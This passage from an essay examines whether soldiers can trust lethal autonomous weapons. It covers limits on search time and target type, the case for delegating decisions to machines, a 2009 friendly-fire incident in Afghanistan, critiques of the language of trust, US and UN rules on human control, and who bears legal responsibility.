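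Limiting how long a drone searches can greatly reduce the chance that it encounters a civilian. Suppose civilians walk through a wood at random times, on average once every two hours. The probability that at least one arrives during a ten-minute search is 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 8 percent. For a six-hour search, it is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. However, the time limit does not make the drone better at recognising a civilian who does arrive.

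Limits on the type of target work better for some targets than for others. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from those that are military only because of their current use. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back on its normal route by the afternoon. A warship remains military, so a commander can predict much more safely that whatever matches its description will be a lawful target.

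A person's status can change even faster than a bus's, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded in a moment. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature.

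It also matters whether the weapon can detect that it is still within its limits. A time limit is easy to check. A boundary on a map is harder, since a false GPS signal could lead a drone across it. A rule to attack only when no civilians are present depends on the weapon's ability to recognise civilians, which is itself in doubt. Danks said of AI in general that developers were good at building systems that worked in particular contexts, but not necessarily at getting them to recognise when the context had changed.

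Limits can therefore make a weapon predictable enough for thin trust when it hunts warships for 20 minutes in a closed area of sea. This is consistent with Roff and Danks's argument, because a weapon with so little discretion is closer to a tool than to the machine they describe. Their argument gets stronger as commanders give the weapon more freedom, which is why they say more autonomy paradoxically leads to less trust.

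### Understanding a weapon's values

The third premise seems to require something that does not exist. Roff and Danks accept that such weapons have no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and that our usual concepts may not fit them, especially if they learn. In the interview, though, Danks explains a weapon's values more practically, as its priorities and the actions available to it.

Suppose the designers of one building-clearing robot penalised delay most heavily in training, while the designers of another gave the heaviest penalty for shooting an unarmed person. A soldier who knew this would expect them to behave differently when someone stepped out of a dark doorway. She could expect this without believing that either robot had the good will that Baier thought trust required.

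The designers know what they penalised, but the software may have learned something slightly different, and it may also misread the scene. A robot that gives great weight to sparing unarmed people will still shoot a man with a broom if it mistakes the broom for a rifle. Danks notes that tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software mistake it for a speed limit sign, and he expects enemies to look hard for such tricks.

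Soldiers also probably lack thick trust in some of the people they depend on. An infantry company calls for fire from artillery crews it has never met, relying on the army to have chosen and trained them properly. Certification could perhaps provide similar assurance about weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) raises "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to human control. But testers cannot assume, as the infantry can of a gunner, that a machine knows what a child is and why nobody should fire at one. They would have to establish much more about the machine before certification could justify the same reliance.

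The fourth premise describes how armed forces worked in 2018. Roff and Danks proposed three changes and suggested that all of them might be necessary. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as some soldiers do for military dogs. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also develop and buy these weapons so that everyone involved understands what they are and how to use them.

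Armed forces have since taken steps toward training every unit with the weapons it will use, but they are still far from doing so. Soldiers fought mock battles alongside armed four-legged robots in a study by Mezzacappa and colleagues, and the Pentagon now wants testers involved from the start of development.

The comparison with dogs is of limited help because a dog keeps roughly the same temperament for years, whereas a software update could change a robot overnight and make much of its handler's experience obsolete. On the other hand, a handler who gets to know one robot learns something about every copy that runs the same software. This matters for attack drones, which explode on their first successful mission and cannot train with anyone beforehand. Even with a handler, the rest of the squad still faces a problem of trust, because they have to trust the handler's judgement of the weapon.

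### The case for delegation

Supporters of autonomous weapons usually start by arguing that soldiers do not need to understand a weapon deeply if it does the job faster, with fewer mistakes and at less risk to their own side.

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. In their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn point out that Patriot and the US Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System can detect incoming threats and fire at them faster than any person. Both have worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon. They favour narrow, well-bounded functions in the weapon itself and say it must be tested before use. They also stress that people make other decisions first, including whether to start an operation and which targets to pursue.

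The argument from force protection is that a machine can take risks in place of a soldier. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a paper in the journal Critical Military Studies, summarises and then attacks a more ambitious argument, which is about accuracy. Supporters hope to program the laws of war into weapons that would follow them more reliably than people do, because they would feel no fear or anger and would process information faster and more accurately. The Royal Australian Navy expects trusted autonomous systems to increase accuracy and reduce incidental harm to civilians. If such a weapon existed, a commander who insisted on using people instead would be choosing to kill more civilians.

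Some philosophers who have doubts about these weapons take the argument seriously. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) defends an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings, although Sparrow is a well-known critic of such weapons. Critics often reply that the weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that these critics treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily work out. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to claims that the weapons are more reliable than people.

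The case from performance is essentially the delegation rule, and it needs the same evidence of how well the machine and the people it would replace perform in the same conditions. That evidence should include the number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose crews attack 100 vehicles a month and are wrong 5 percent of the time, while autonomous drones are wrong only 2 percent of the time but are cheap enough to attack 1,000. The crews hit 5 wrong vehicles a month and the drones hit 20. A commander might still defend using the drones because they also hit far more of the right vehicles, but couldn't claim that they make war safer for civilians. The higher number of mistakes is a good reason to limit the number of attacks, as the UN draft suggests.

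### A friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues against delegation from his own experience. In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

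He concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers decide which by inferring intent from the whole situation. In his view, AI only compares its inputs with statistical patterns, and more data or computing power will not give it judgement. He makes an exception for uncluttered settings, such as high altitude and open ocean, where autonomous weapons may work.

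The incident is an odd choice, since the error was human. Ramos's judgement failed even with experienced troops, air support and several sources that agreed. The sources may not have been independent, because snipers who know from an intercept that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. Ramos also had thick trust in his men, which shows that understanding someone's values does not protect against their honest mistakes. He acknowledges that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

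He proposes that AI should inform decisions and a person should make them. This division of labour is harder to maintain than he implies. Most participants in the drone-strike experiments by Holbrook and colleagues deferred to a robot whose advice was random, and a tired platoon leader under fire would have even less chance to check a machine's advice. His exception is also too broad, because Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the sky, an environment he describes as structured and predictable.

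If Ramos means by "judgement" the ability to tell a child at play from a bomber, he is predicting what AI cannot do, and well-designed trials could prove him wrong. If he means that someone should weigh the decision to kill and answer for it, no improvement in accuracy would meet his objection. The incident supports the second meaning much better than the first, because he got the facts wrong but knew straight away that the decision was his.

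### Criticism of the focus on trust

In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems* (2018), the military ethicist Jai Galliott criticises military leaders for typically treating trust as an engineering problem with a largely technical solution, when engineering is only one part of the challenge. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, similarly concludes that solving problems of data and interpretability will not be enough, and that armed forces must also change their command structures, culture and leadership. Roff made a related point in an interview with the Carnegie Council, saying that if an organisation's culture has not prepared it for a robot, people will not use the robot as its designers intended, even if it is the best in the world.

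Some researchers separate tolerance from trust altogether. *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* defines tolerance as resilience to the uncanny sense of isolation and displacement people may feel around autonomous machines. A soldier could believe that an armed robot works well and still hate going on patrol with it.

The best reply to Galliott is that soldiers' acceptance of a weapon is not evidence that it is safe. An army could change its culture until every soldier was comfortable with a robot that could not recognise a surrender. Engineers and testers have to find out whether the robot deserves trust, and good leadership cannot do that for them. But Galliott does explain why soldiers reject or misuse machines that work.

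*Trusting technology to wage war* argues, more radically, that talk of trust and ethics helps armed forces adopt autonomous weapons while drawing attention away from whom they will use them against and why. It examines American, British and Australian defence documents. The British defence AI strategy, for example, aims to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" legitimate development. The Royal Australian Navy writes that it *will* develop trusted autonomous capabilities, without allowing that people might find them untrustworthy. An expert who worked on an "ethical" targeting system said that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie", and American and Australian documents contrast their own concern for trust with their adversaries' attitude.

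These quotations show that officials use the word "trust" to promote the technology, but not how much difference the word makes. The paper acknowledges that it has not traced any effect on military practice or policy, or found out how audiences respond. Its documents were chosen because they used the language of trust, so they cannot show how dominant that language is. Calibrated trust is also poorly suited to promoting weapons, because it sometimes means using them less.

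Whether a weapon works and whether a war is just are not entirely separate questions, though a defender of trust research could argue that they are and that engineers can answer only the first. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar distinction between the decision to start an operation and the use of a particular weapon. But when testers report that a weapon identifies hostile people correctly 98 percent of the time, somebody has already decided who counts as hostile. If that person chose the wrong people, a more accurate weapon would kill more of them. An operator whose trust in the weapon was perfectly calibrated would still have no reason to notice the mistake.

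### What the rules require

The main American rule, the Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person need not approve each attack, since the policy also covers weapons that need no intervention after activation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that the quoted phrase still lacked a clear definition, and treated the 2023 version as current.

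The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply a definition in a draft defence bill that it finished on 10 June 2026. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Testers would have to check it in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The office responsible for this testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In October, Horowitz and Kahn criticised the draft as dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation". *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was then pressing ahead, with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announcing initiatives to speed up the adoption of drones and AI.

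Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but it has no agreed definition either. Some campaigners take it to mean that a machine should never make the decision to kill. Danks describes it as a person's chance to examine the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to start the mission, knowing that nobody may be able to recall the weapon. *Trusting technology to wage war* notes that many armed forces, including those of the United States and Australia, think their existing legal reviews of weapons are enough.

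The ICRC considers control meaningful only if the people responsible for a weapon can predict what it will do. UN negotiators have repeatedly disagreed over whether to put this in writing. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* criticized the December draft for no longer requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's August paper shows that similar requirements were back in the draft by the summer. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the expert group adopted its final report in September without them, and Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The negotiators thus removed the conditions for both thin trust, which depends on predictability and reliability,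 and thick trust, which depends on explanations.

The final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it does not read this as a new legal standard or a demand for constant direct control. In November, the treaty's member states gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, and JURIST reports that they left open whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the states reached this wording overnight. By 3:30 in the morning, they had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

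International texts also mention automation bias, though in mild terms. The expert group's December 2025 draft says that states *should* take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible", before deployment and throughout a weapon's life. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, calls for training that helps people understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Neither text sets a test that a weapon or its crew must pass, so an army could comply by adding an hour to a training course, even if its operators became no better at rejecting wrong labels.

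### Legality and responsibility

McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that engineers tend to describe the relationship between people and AI in terms of trust, while lawyers describe it in terms of control. The difference matters because trust allows for some uncertainty about what a machine will do, but lawyers ask whether the people responsible can reliably guide its behaviour.

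The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. An operator's trust in a weapon does not show that an attack meets these requirements. Suppose she trusts a drone to recognise a certain kind of rocket launcher, and it does so correctly. If the launcher is parked beside a crowded clinic, the attack may still be unlawful because of the harm to the people inside. Her trust in the drone's ability to recognise launchers was well calibrated, but recognising a launcher does not involve judging whether the harm would be excessive. An attack can also be lawful when the operator has little trust in the weapon.

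Her reasons for trusting the weapon may still matter afterwards. An investigator would probably judge her more leniently if she relied on thorough tests in similar conditions than if she relied on a sales briefing. But this does not make anyone else less responsible. If the test results were false, the investigator would have to investigate the people who ran the tests or relied on them to approve the weapon.

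Philosophers disagree about whether there will always be someone to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman attributes to Sparrow the view that nobody could reasonably be held to account if such a weapon committed a war crime. Schieman replies that we can assign the blame using our existing moral understanding of war. Danks thinks that in Western armed forces the blame would fall on whoever deployed the weapon, which gives commanders a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. Under the UN experts' draft, people and states cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

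That principle does not identify the responsible person in a particular case. When Ramos's platoon fired at the wrong place, he could name who was responsible within moments. With an autonomous weapon, one officer may set the search area, another may approve the type of target, a contractor may update the software and an operator may press the launch button. Each trusts that the others have done their part. To find out whose mistake led to a death, investigators would need the kind of record that the Senate committee wants weapons to keep, but a drone that explodes on its target may destroy the only copy.
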